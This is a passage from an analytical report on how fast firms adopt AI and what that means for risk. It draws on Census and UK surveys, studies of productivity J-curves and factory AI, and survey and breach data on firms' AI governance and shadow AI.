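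Surveys that differ fourfold on the level of AI adoption give fairly similar estimates of its speed. In the new Census series, use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, so the odds of use grew at about 66 percent a year. Under the old wording, the odds grew by about 75 percent in the year to September 2025. British executives reported a rise from 61 to 71 percent over roughly nine months, equivalent to growth in the odds of about 80 percent a year, and the worker survey's rise from 31 to 41 percent is equivalent to 53 percent. Adoption at these rates is much faster than that of electric motors and much slower than that of hybrid corn in Iowa.

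If adoption continues at the pace in the Census data, going from 10 to 90 percent of firms will take just under nine years, and AI use will pass 50 percent around the end of 2028. This extrapolation assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. But the ceiling of an S-curve can't be determined from its lower part, and the same data also fit a steeper curve in which half of firms never find a use for AI and adoption levels off just under 50 percent in the early 2030s.

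### Workers who start without the firm

The Census supplement also asked firms, including those that reported no AI in any business function, whether employees had used AI to help with their work. Workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Bonney and colleagues find that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and that some firms adopt AI without their workers using it for their own tasks.

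This is the closest thing to an official measure of shadow AI, but it is a rough one. The worker question covers six months and the main question two weeks, so part of the difference between 23 and 18 percent may be firms whose use was occasional. More importantly, someone at the firm answered the survey, so it captures only use that the firm knows about, even if nobody approved it. The invented insurer's underwriters, who paste medical reports into personal accounts, would appear in the figure only if the respondent had noticed them.

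Comparing the Census with the worker survey suggests that the Census forms miss some AI use. Firms whose respondents report that workers use AI employ 41 percent of the workforce, and 41 percent of workers say they use generative AI at work. If all of those users worked at the reporting firms, practically everyone there would have to use it. That is very unlikely, because Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. More likely, many people use AI at firms whose respondents answered "no" or "do not know".

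Some of those respondents may have thought a few drafted emails too trivial to mention, and the two surveys cover slightly different people, since the Census leaves out farms and businesses without employees. Because executives now report such high rates themselves, Allen doubts that shadow AI still accounts for much of the gap between surveys. That reasoning works for the executive survey, but it doesn't explain why the Census respondents report so little, or show that executives know which uses their staff have found. An executive can truthfully tick "text generation" because of one licensed tool without knowing that employees use five others.

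### Agents and their authority

Risk depends more on what an AI system can do than on whether a firm has one. The main surveys don't distinguish an assistant that drafts a payment instruction from an agent that sends the money, since both count as AI in finance and accounting. The Census question mentions "virtual agents" only as an example of AI, and the list in *Firm Data on AI* has no entry for agents, so a firm's agents would fall under text generation or "other".

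In the Census data, 66 percent of firms using AI said that it only supplemented what employees did. Among firms that had handed over tasks completely, 71 percent had handed over a small number. These answers suggest that most firms had given AI little independence by the start of 2026. But they are a weak guide to how much authority AI has, because even a single task given to an agent can be a consequential one, such as approving refunds.

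Software development has the best data on agents in live work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the study could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet started. Assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the amount of finished software rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of the changes back for revision.

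In these firms, AI work measurably arrived faster than people could check it, and the firms accepted delays rather than approve it unchecked. But software may be a favorable case. Its developers were reviewing each other's changes long before AI arrived, so agents' work went into an existing review queue. These firms were also customers of a company that tracks engineering work, which suggests they were unusually interested in how that work was going. The insurer's marketing department has no such queue, and a bad email there would go straight to customers.

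Interviews give some sense of how firms move from giving workers access to AI to delegating work to it. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on conversations with people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. Some companies automated from the top down and others let employees experiment, and the most valuable uses often came from reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sells the models and chose the companies from its own customers, so the interviews are evidence of what can happen rather than how often it does. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives describe a more common situation, in which companies have spent billions on giving workers access but mostly haven't worked out what to do next. This seems similar to early factory electrification, when owners installed a big electric motor to turn the old shafts without reorganizing the work.

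### The case that diffusion is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from adoption and diffusion, in which people and organizations start using the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital can't retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and renegotiate its liability that often.

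*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that limits on adoption will slow firms most where mistakes are costly. A firm can try out an AI tool for writing slogans and throw away the bad ones, but it can't find out by trial and error whether a system is fit to dose patients, and regulators wouldn't let it. Even a critical reply, *ai is not normal technology*, credits the essay's point that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

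Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. If deployment is slow, firms and regulators have time to build up their checks, and if dangerous uses are deployed most slowly, they have the most time to prepare for those. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan still defended the framework, provided that no discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, breaks the pattern.

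Finance and insurance firms use AI more than the average firm, even though errors in finance are expensive and the industry is heavily regulated. In May 2026, 33.9 percent of them used it, against 19.8 percent of all firms, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail, where most errors are less expensive. Among very large information, professional services and finance firms, it was 50 to 60 percent at the start of the year. Health care is also above the national average, though by November the difference had fallen to 0.3 percentage points.

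But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about tasks, and these rates are for firms. A bank that uses AI only to edit its newsletter counts as a finance firm using AI. How firms use AI looks more like the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Among firms using AI, 52 percent have it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development and 41 percent in IT. Production, distribution and purchasing come last. Where workers use generative AI, the most common task by far is writing or editing, at 85 percent. In most of the popular uses, a person handles the output before it can cause harm.

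This supports the argument but doesn't settle it. Language models are good at text, so firms would start with text even if they gave no thought to the consequences of errors. Adoption in finance also fits poorly with the slow-diffusion view. Under the old, narrower Census question, which was meant to leave out incidental uses, finance's adoption rate rose from about 7 to about 17 percent in the year to September 2025, growing faster than in the other large industries Allen compared. Some of that growth was surely in work that matters to customers.

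A proper test would compare how quickly firms in one industry adopt AI for tasks where mistakes are more and less costly. For instance, it could compare the share of lenders that let AI draft letters with the share that let it refuse applicants. If the second share rose as quickly as the first, that would be evidence against the claim that costly errors slow adoption. It would also help to know who bears the loss, since in the model of Catalini and colleagues a costly error need not slow down a firm whose customers bear most of it.

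The survey record is compatible with the forecast of decades because it tracks when firms start using AI anywhere, not how much they use it. Going from 10 to 90 percent of firms in nine years would be quick, but much of that use could be light. Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow", and the executives in *Firm Data on AI* who used AI averaged only an hour and a half a week. If AI could be measured the way David measured motors, by the share of the work it does, adoption would be much further behind.

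### Reading risk from a rate of use

Suppose the insurer fills in the Census form in January and again in December, answering "yes" both times. In between, it adds 240 uses of AI, reviews 144 of them and authorizes its finance agent to pay invoices. None of this changes the adoption rate, because a survey that counts firms records only each firm's first use. Firms could triple their pace of deployment while national adoption stayed flat, so slow adoption across the economy doesn't mean that any particular firm is deploying AI slowly.

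Roughly three in ten of the firms using AI in October 2026 had adopted it since the previous November, and the share is higher if other firms stopped using it in that time. If firms learn to check AI's answers by doing it, many have had less than a year to learn. Many adopters are also tiny. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, and 23.3 percent of firms that size use AI, averaged over the six surveys to early October. They therefore make up more than half of all firms using it. A firm that small won't have a risk team, and the owner who writes the prompt is often the only person who could check the answer. Its mistakes are usually small, but a hundred thousand small firms relying on the same model could all make the same mistake.

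Firms also seem to anticipate their adoption of AI. During the supplement, 22 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate passed that level in early August 2026, slightly later than expected. Allen found a similar match for the first half of 2025. A firm that can forecast its use of AI six months ahead could in principle hire and train reviewers in that time. However, the match is between totals, so it doesn't show whether firms whose employees started using AI before the firm adopted it had anticipated that use.

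The surveys don't measure whether firms prepare in this way. The 2025 questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* includes questions on whether a business trained staff, developed new workflows or changed how it manages data to use AI, which are all signs of absorption. It has no question about who checks the output, how often it is wrong or what an AI system may do without approval. The survey would be much more useful with one more question, on whether any AI system at the business can spend money, change records or contact customers before a person reviews the action.

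## The productivity J-curve and the cost of absorbing AI

Rearranging factories for electric motors cost money years before it raised output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turned this pattern into a theory of why productivity statistics are misleading while a major new technology spreads. The theory covers the hidden costs of putting a technology to use, which may include monitoring AI. Firms can postpone monitoring more easily than most of these costs.

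### Work that the accounts leave out

Suppose 100 people in an insurer's claims department settle 100,000 claims a year, or 1,000 each. One year, ten of them stop handling claims to rewrite procedures, clean up customer records and train colleagues to use AI. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims, so measured productivity drops to 900 claims per employee. The next year, all 100 handle claims again and, thanks to the new procedures, settle 112,000. Measured productivity rises to 1,120.

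Accountants leave out the same asset twice. In the first year, ten people produced better procedures, records and skills, which accountants don't count as output. If these are worth the 10,000 claims the insurer gave up to get them, true output was still 100,000. In the second year, the new procedures help settle claims, but accountants don't count them as an input. If the procedures do the work of 12 people and are then obsolete, the insurer used the equivalent of 112 people, who settled 1,000 claims each, so true productivity never changed.

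Y is counted output and X is counted inputs. U is the value of the intangibles built this year, and S is the contribution of intangibles built earlier.

measured productivity = Y / X

true productivity = (Y + U) / (X + S)

The measured figure is too low whenever U/Y is greater than S/X. This happens early on, when the firm is building a lot and using little of what it has built. In the insurer's first year, U/Y is 11 percent and S/X is zero. In the second year, U/Y is zero and S/X is 12 percent, so the measured figure is too high.

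The paper's own formula is for growth rates. For one type of capital, it is:

true growth − measured growth = m × (I/Y) × (growth of I − growth of K)

Productivity statistics count a firm's investment in AI but leave out the intangible investment that goes with it, such as retraining and reorganization. Suppose a firm spends 1 percent of its output on AI, and each dollar comes with $4 of these uncounted intangibles. If AI spending grows by 40 percent while the capital stock grows by 10 percent, the statistics understate productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if the firm still spends heavily on intangibles. When investment grows more slowly than capital, the statistics overstate productivity growth.

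Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate intangible investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at $5 more for each extra dollar of computers it owns, they attribute the other $4 to intangibles and adjustment costs. After adjusting for intangibles related to software and hardware, they put US productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Their numbers for AI were much less certain. In their 2018 working paper, they calculated that each dollar of AI investment would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of intangibles to account for the whole slowdown in US growth. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, and a revised abstract calls the AI effects "small but growing". The method also assumes that investors price firms correctly, so during an AI boom it could count overoptimism as organizational capital.

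### Losses in American factories

The only problem in the insurer example is measurement, but McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that factories adopting AI suffered a real loss. Their December 2025 draft, marked preliminary, uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017 and tracks their growth to 2021.

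The data predate ChatGPT. AI in this study means systems such as cameras that spot defects, software that predicts machine failures and vehicles that steer themselves around a plant. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. The study combines each plant's uses of AI into an index and estimates how productivity changes when the index rises by one standard deviation. That is a large step because most plants had no AI.

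| Comparison | Change in productivity per standard deviation of AI use |
|---|---|
| Plants similar in size, industry, management and equipment, 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |
| Plants that did and did not report a lack of AI expertise, 2021 | −44% |

Without most of these adjustments, plants with more AI appear to do better, because larger plants use more of it. Even the adjusted comparison in the first row could hide losses, because well-run plants that expect to gain from AI are more likely to adopt it.

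The third row gives an estimate meant to correct for this selection. The survey asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and about 12 percent cited a lack of AI expertise. McElheran and colleagues assume that having this expertise makes a plant use more AI but doesn't otherwise affect how well it runs. Plants that didn't report the problem scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labor productivity was about 6 percent lower. If AI use explains the whole productivity difference, dividing that difference by 0.083 gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. Converted from logarithms, the effect is a 54 percent loss of labor productivity, or 44 percent after accounting for the plant's equipment.

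Part of the 6 percent difference could have some other cause. For example, overconfident managers might deny lacking expertise and also run their plants badly. If other causes explained half of the difference, the 54 percent loss would shrink to 32 percent, because the division multiplies any mistake by 12. McElheran and colleagues checked custom workshops and single-plant firms, two groups in which the answer about expertise didn't predict AI use. It didn't significantly predict productivity there either, as their assumption requires. But the check is weak because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 6 percent difference.

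The 44 percent figure also applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise. These plants make up about 3 percent of the sample and are much less likely than average to be highly digitized. McElheran and colleagues say the figure doesn't represent digitally advanced adopters. A loss of 1 or 2 percent is a better guide for a typical plant.

In an April 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues claimed "causal evidence" and a loss of around 60 percentage points, a figure repeated in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. They had read a logarithmic estimate of −0.587 as a percentage. In the December draft they kept the same estimate but converted it correctly. By July 2025 they had removed "causal evidence" from the abstract. In December they wrote that they did not aim to produce definitive causal estimates, though they still wrote in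 places that AI "causes" losses.

### Half-finished goods and lost routines

McElheran and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use added $2.9 million to the yearly change in a plant's work-in-progress inventory, which averaged $445,000. Many American factories keep this inventory low so that problems show up quickly, and a rise suggests that one stage of production is no longer keeping pace with the next. An accounting error alone wouldn't produce extra half-finished goods. Plants also bought robots and cut staff. These estimates depend on the same expertise question as the 44 percent loss, so their direction is more believable than their size.

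The estimated effect of AI on productivity is worse for older businesses. In the firm data, which don't depend on that question, it turns from a gain to a loss at a firm age of about 13 years. In the plant data, plants at least 25 years old account for essentially all of the estimated loss.

One reason may be that AI displaced routines that had worked. McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and engineers ran quality audits, so the whole plant could use what individuals noticed. The Census survey asks about similar "structured management" practices, such as setting targets and reviewing performance figures. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use lowered old plants' scores on these practices by 0.83 standard deviations relative to younger plants. McElheran and colleagues single out reviews of performance figures by ordinary workers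 and workers' awareness of production targets.

They describe this as old plants abandoning the practices, which is probably too strong for worker reviews and awareness of targets. Much of the difference comes from younger plants doing more. With more AI, the score for worker reviews rises by 0.17 at younger plants and falls by 0.11 at old ones, while the score for awareness of targets rises by 0.25 at younger plants and falls by only 0.04 at old ones. The overall management score, however, falls substantially at old plants, by about 0.71 standard deviations. But the analysis compares different plants in 2021 and doesn't follow the same plant before and after adoption. Across all plants, those that monitor production more closely also use more AI, and *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern.

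The December draft attributes roughly half of old plants' productivity loss to weaker management, up from a third in April, although the underlying estimates are the same. The new share comes from dividing the 32 percent loss attributed to management by the total loss of 68 percent. But losses compound, so a plant that had lost 32 percent would have to lose another 53 percent of what remained to be down 68 percent in total. On that basis, the April share of about a third is more accurate.

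### How much the survivors recovered

Among firms that used AI by 2017 and were still in the data in 2021, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more employment growth and 0.5 percent more sales growth over the four years. Between 2012 and 2017, the same difference in AI use had been associated with a 2.6 percent fall in sales. By that measure, the surviving firms had begun to recover but had regained less than a fifth of what they lost. The estimates show no extra sales growth for firms older than about 40 years.

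Leaving out the firms that disappeared makes the recovery look better than it was. Suppose eight of ten adopters grow by 3 percent and the other two shrink by 20 percent. Average growth is −1.6 percent, but if those two close, the survivors average 3 percent. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the later gains they estimate are probably biased upward and that they can't tell when the benefits of AI begin to exceed its costs.

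### Is monitoring one of the costs firms postpone?

The insurer has a reason to postpone setting up logs and checking samples of the AI's work. Suppose four of the ten people it took off claims were going to do this. If it sends those four back to claims, the department settles 94,000 claims in the first year instead of 90,000, and measured productivity falls by 6 percent instead of 10. The second year looks just as good as it would have with the checks, unless the errors are bad enough to slow the work down. A shallow dip in productivity could therefore mean that a firm has absorbed AI well or that it has skipped the checking.

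*The Productivity J-Curve* mentions training, new processes and managerial experience among the intangibles, but not monitoring. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve because firms have adopted the tools while verification and governance have lagged behind. This is an interpretation of the field, not a measurement of what firms spend on checking.

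The factory study comes closest to a measurement, but it is about monitoring production. The Census Bureau didn't ask whether anyone logged the AI's errors or was responsible for them. One can reasonably infer that a plant where fewer workers look at defect figures would be slower to notice a camera system passing bad parts. That could be wrong, because the survey's AI uses included quality control and equipment maintenance, so the AI may have taken over some of the monitoring. Old plants' lower productivity suggests that the new arrangement worked less well than the old one, but productivity can fall without more mistakes going unnoticed.

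Defect, recall and injury rates would help settle this. If they rose after adoption mainly at plants that had lost their worker reviews, AI risk was probably going unmonitored. If they stayed flat while productivity fell, the lost routines hurt output but not safety.

### Why absorption takes time

A firm that has fallen behind on absorbing AI can't always catch up by spending more. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call the extra cost of hurrying "time compression diseconomies". For example, students in a one-year MBA program may learn less than those in a two-year program even if the school doubles everything except time. Crash research programs also tend to achieve less than programs that spend the same money over a longer period.

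A firm can gain less know-how by spending the same total faster. Suppose the know-how it gains each month is the square root of what it spends that month. Spending 1 unit a month for a year produces 12 units of know-how, whereas spending 2 units a month for six months produces about 8.5. The square root is invented, but any formula with diminishing returns to monthly spending gives a similar result. The J-curve model includes the same idea, since a firm loses increasing amounts of output as it invests faster. A later entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* lists limits on absorption among the causes of this effect.

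Some of the insurer's delay comes from having to wait for winter. Doubling the number of reviewers in June would let them read twice as many summaries, but it wouldn't show them how the chatbot handles winter storm claims. They could test it on last winter's letters, which would help if this winter's are similar.

### Dutch firms that expanded too fast

Vermeulen and Barkema (2002), in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope*, measured the cost of speed in a different kind of expansion. They followed 22 large Dutch companies from 1967 to 1992 as these set up or bought 741 foreign operations, and compared each company's return on assets with how fast it had expanded. In one of their models, the change in return on assets, in percentage points, is:

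0.412 × subsidiaries − 0.108 × subsidiaries × speed

Speed is the average number of new subsidiaries per year. The estimates for a company ten years after its first foreign expansion would be:

| New subsidiaries per year | Subsidiaries after ten years | Change in return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | +1.8 points |
| 2 | 20 | +3.9 points |
| 5 | 50 | −6.4 points |

Each subsidiary contributes most in the company that expands slowest, but that company has few subsidiaries. The best speed in this model is about two subsidiaries a year, and the benefit disappears at just under four. The companies averaged about one a year, so most could have profited from going faster. Vermeulen and Barkema conclude that firms in the sample typically didn't overstrain themselves. The result supports a limit on speed, but that limit is well above the speed at which most firms expanded.

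Companies that expanded in bursts also profited less than those that expanded steadily. Vermeulen and Barkema suggest that managers can't absorb too much new experience at once, and that firms forget what they learned during long pauses. A simpler reason to avoid bursts with AI is that they leave more uses running without review for longer. If all 240 of the insurer's new uses arrived in January instead of evenly over the year, the backlog at the end of December would still be 96, but the total time that uses ran without review would be about three times as long.

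The Dutch sample includes only companies that survived to 1992, and some may have expanded quickly because they were already in trouble. The estimated harm from expanding quickly also falls by about 40 percent once the model includes how irregular the expansion was and how widely it spread across countries and industries. A foreign subsidiary takes far more managerial attention than a chatbot, so a firm can surely absorb more than two new uses of AI a year. But the idea of a best speed, which depends on how much managers have to learn from each addition, carries over to AI.

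### What executives report

If a J-curve dip were large and common in today's firms, executives should have noticed it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. This looks like a flat line followed by a modest rise. Firms could be reporting no effect because losses and gains cancel out, because they use AI only lightly, or because nobody noticed a dip of 1 or 2 percent.

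Baslandze and colleagues found that firms had already made productivity gains from AI, with the largest in finance and high-skill services, and that executives expected more in 2026. Executives perceived larger gains than the measured data showed. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue is arriving late, which fits the J-curve. Executives may also overrate a tool they have paid for. Asking the same firms again in two years could help distinguish these explanations, because delayed revenue should eventually appear in their accounts.

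Some economists think the upswing has begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that the United States is moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase". *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Alex Imas, March 2026) also reports signs of AI gains in newly revised national data. But national figures can't show whether AI is responsible, and the J-curve is too easy to fit to them, because its proponents can read slow growth as investment and fast growth as harvest. A better test would compare firms that spent heavily on training and reorganization with similar firms that bought the same AI and changed little. If the first group didn't later grow faster, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

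### Does generative AI need less adjustment?

The factory losses may be weak evidence of what will happen at a law firm or an insurer. A camera system on a production line needs sensors, training data and often new machinery, while an employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, and it can already process ordinary documents. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on US banks, notes that recent work on generative AI suggests it affects productivity faster than earlier technologies did. McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms that were already digital "have a much easier ride".

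The objection is right about the cost of getting started, but it is less convincing once a firm gives AI a larger part of a process. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents slowed down code review, which shows that generative AI can also require changes in the surrounding work, even in digital firms. *The Innovation Tax* also cites research on earlier information technology, which found that firms that combined the technology with decentralized decisions gained three to five times as much as firms that only bought it. The paper cautions that gains on single tasks may not add up across an economy.

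Easy adoption could even make the monitoring problem worse. When a factory absorbs AI badly, managers can see half-finished goods pile up, and falling profits give them a reason to slow down. The insurer's unreviewed summaries create no visible backlog, and its claims department may work faster from the first week. If generative AI causes no initial dip in productivity, firms lose an early sign of trouble and a cost that would have limited how fast they deploy it.

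## What surveys and breach records say about firms' controls

When badly absorbed AI doesn't slow a firm down, managers learn about the AI's errors only if the firm has set up a way to check for them. Governments, consultancies and security companies have surveyed firms about whether they have such checks. The survey with the best sample has only one question about them, so any further detail has to come from surveys with worse samples.

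### One question to British businesses

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is an official survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses for it between August and December 2025. Ipsos picked them at random from a business database, reached nearly all of them by telephone and asked to interview the senior person most responsible for cyber security. DSIT left out sole traders and public bodies, and weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region.

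Twenty-one percent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4 percent were adopting AI and 6 percent were actively considering it. Ipsos asked these 31 percent whether they had any cyber security practices aimed specifically at the risks of using AI.

| Answer | Share of businesses using, adopting or considering AI |
|---|---|
| Yes | 24% |
| No, but may add them in the next 12 months | 38% |
| No, and no plans to | 31% |
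| Don't know (the remainder) | 7% |

DSIT's summary describes the second group as planning to add these practices, but the option respondents heard was only that they "may" do so. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that these firms will introduce controls.

The 24 percent may understate control among actual users, but not by much, because it includes firms that are only considering AI and may not need rules for it yet. The firms that answered yes are about 7 percent of all businesses, so even if all of them already used AI, they would be only about 35 percent of users. Roughly two-thirds of British firms using AI therefore had no such practices, or had a security lead who didn't know of any.

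Larger firms use more AI and have more controls. DSIT's main release breaks down adoption and several ordinary security measures by firm size, but not the 24 percent figure.

| | All businesses | 50 to 249 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has adopted some AI tools | 21% | 39% | 45% |
| Has a formal cyber security policy | 36% | 75% | 89% |
| Assessed its cyber risks in the past year | 30% | 62% | 72% |
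| Keeps a list of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Does some security or user monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Reviewed risks from its immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

These figures make the 24 percent look less like a problem specific to AI. Most British businesses are very small, and most hadn't assessed their cyber risks in the past year. But the businesses that answered the AI question are larger than average, so one would expect them to have better controls than average, and they don't seem to.

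The row on suppliers matters because most firms buy their AI from someone else. In response to a question about buying software in general, 38 percent of businesses said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. That is a fairly sensible way to choose a vendor with secure servers, but it does nothing to catch errors in an AI's output, such as a claims summary that omits the one fact the claim depended on.

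DSIT's question has the same limitation, since it is about cyber security. An insurer could answer yes because it banned staff from pasting customer data into its chatbot, even if nobody read the chatbot's summaries. If it checked every summary but had no security rules for the chatbot, it should answer no. Firms could also answer yes whether they have a line in the staff handbook or a team that reads logs every day.

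Ipsos did not ask this question of the 45 percent of businesses that said AI was irrelevant to them. Some of their employees probably use it anyway, as the US Census Bureau found in firms that hadn't formally adopted AI. Security leads may also be unaware of some of the AI used in their own firms. Even at large businesses, they reported an adoption rate of 45 percent, while senior executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* at about the same time reported a British rate of 71 percent. The two surveys differ in sample and wording, so the gap is at best a hint that security leads are missing some AI use.

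The 24 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way, given the survey's effective sample size. That margin doesn't account for any bias from firms that didn't take part. Only 7 percent of sampled businesses completed an interview, or 13 percent after DSIT adjusts for unusable and ineligible records. DSIT thinks firms may also give answers that flatter them, in which case the true share with controls would be lower.

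Ipsos also held longer interviews with some respondents. A small utilities or production business described AI as a "slow burn" and ran only a very restricted chatbot on its website, so it was controlling its risk mostly by not deploying AI. At a medium-sized retailer or wholesaler, the respondent had pointed out that new customer-records software lacked multi-factor authentication, and the firm adopted it anyway. The software wasn't necessarily AI, but the case shows that a firm can find a problem with a tool and still adopt it.

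### "Mature" governance of agents

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in companies, all of them directly involved in their organization's AI program. Only 21 percent said their organization had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte says the rest lack controls such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring that flags odd behavior, and audit trails of the full chain of an agent's actions.

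These safeguards are close to what monitoring capacity means for an agent, so the question is more relevant than DSIT's. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as mature. If the insurer keeps complete logs of its finance agent and requires sign-off on payments above $1,000, but has no real-time alerts, one manager there might call its governance mature and another might not. An organization without mature governance might have two of the three safeguards or none, which makes a large difference to its risk. Some of these organizations may have had no agents to govern.

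Deloitte also found that 74 percent of respondents expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Even if that group includes every organization with mature governance, 53 percent of the sample expected to reach that level of use but lacked mature governance when they answered. They had some time to build it, but finding out whether they did would take a second survey of the same organizations.

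Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits from reporting a large gap. That is a reason to be careful with the label "mature", which sets a high bar, but not to doubt the count. Many respondents were in effect grading their own programs, which gave them an incentive to make the gap look smaller.

### What breached organizations report

IBM publishes a yearly study of what data breaches cost. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM sponsors and analyzes them. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) summarizes the latest edition, which covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The previous edition, described in a press release (IBM, 2025), covered 600 organizations breached in the preceding 12 months.

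| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| No AI governance policy at all | 41% | 35% |
| Policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| *No finished policy (sum of the two)* | *63%* | *68%* |
| Approval required before AI is deployed | 45% | 38% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing of AI | 22% | 25% |
| Incidents involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

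Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) presented the rise from 63 to 68 percent as a sign that oversight isn't keeping pace with adoption. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis that Emerging Europe republished, breaks the figure down and shows that fewer organizations had no policy at all, while many more were writing one. Some of the organizations writing a policy may already have had one for chatbots and reopened it to deal with agents. The fall in controls is harder to dismiss, because five of the six controls that Ponemon measured in both years became less common.

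The changes are small for samples of this size. Between two random samples of 600 organizations, chance alone could easily produce a five-point rise in missing policies, though a seven-point fall in required approval would be slightly more than chance usually produces. Ponemon doesn't pick organizations at random, so margins of error don't strictly apply.

The base for the control percentages is also unclear. Accounts of the 2026 edition present them as shares of all breached organizations, but in 2025 IBM described the 34 percent that audited for unsanctioned AI as a share of the organizations that had a policy. If that base applies to approval in both years, the share of all breached organizations requiring approval fell from about 17 percent to about 12. That would be far lower than the share in the table, but the trend would be less certain because each figure would come from only about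 200 organizations.

IBM reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of the organizations that had an AI policy did not regularly audit for AI use outside it.

### Shadow AI in breaches

The share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 percent, an increase far too large to be chance. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) and the other accounts report it without much explanation. Employees may have used more unapproved AI. Investigators may also have become more likely to look for it after a breach, in which case some of the earlier incidents involved shadow AI that nobody noticed. Because each edition covers different organizations, a change in the sample could also have contributed.

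Shadow AI can also be involved in a breach without causing it. As unapproved AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will turn up in more incidents even if it makes none of them more likely. IBM studies only organizations that had a breach, so it can't tell whether shadow AI makes breaches more likely. It would need to know how common shadow AI is in similar organizations that had no breach.

IBM puts the average cost of a breach involving shadow AI at $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. About half of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, 42 percent disrupted operations and around one in five led to a regulatory fine. The invented insurer's underwriters could plausibly compromise data by pasting medical reports into personal accounts. The figures don't cover an underwriter who trusts a wrong summary and misprices a policy, because that isn't a data breach.

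Finding shadow AI takes active work. ComplexDiscovery recommends checking network traffic, browser data, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions, arguing that an acceptable-use memo won't reveal an analyst's use of a consumer chatbot. In the UK survey, only 33 percent of businesses monitored user activity. Most of the rest would probably learn about shadow AI only through an employee's mention or an incident.

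### How far to trust the breach sample

IBM reports that 92 percent of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on who could access their AI. For comparison, only 40 percent of all the breached organizations in IBM's data used access controls on AI models and data, and 21 percent had a security incident involving an AI model or application. If these figures use the same definitions of access controls and AI incidents, about 4 percent of the organizations with access controls had an AI incident, compared with about 32 percent of those without.

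Part of the eightfold difference is probably hindsight, which weakens it as an argument for access controls. After a break-in, investigators are likely to conclude that the controls weren't "proper", while an organization whose AI nobody attacked can describe the same controls as adequate. Organizations with access controls may also be more careful in other ways.

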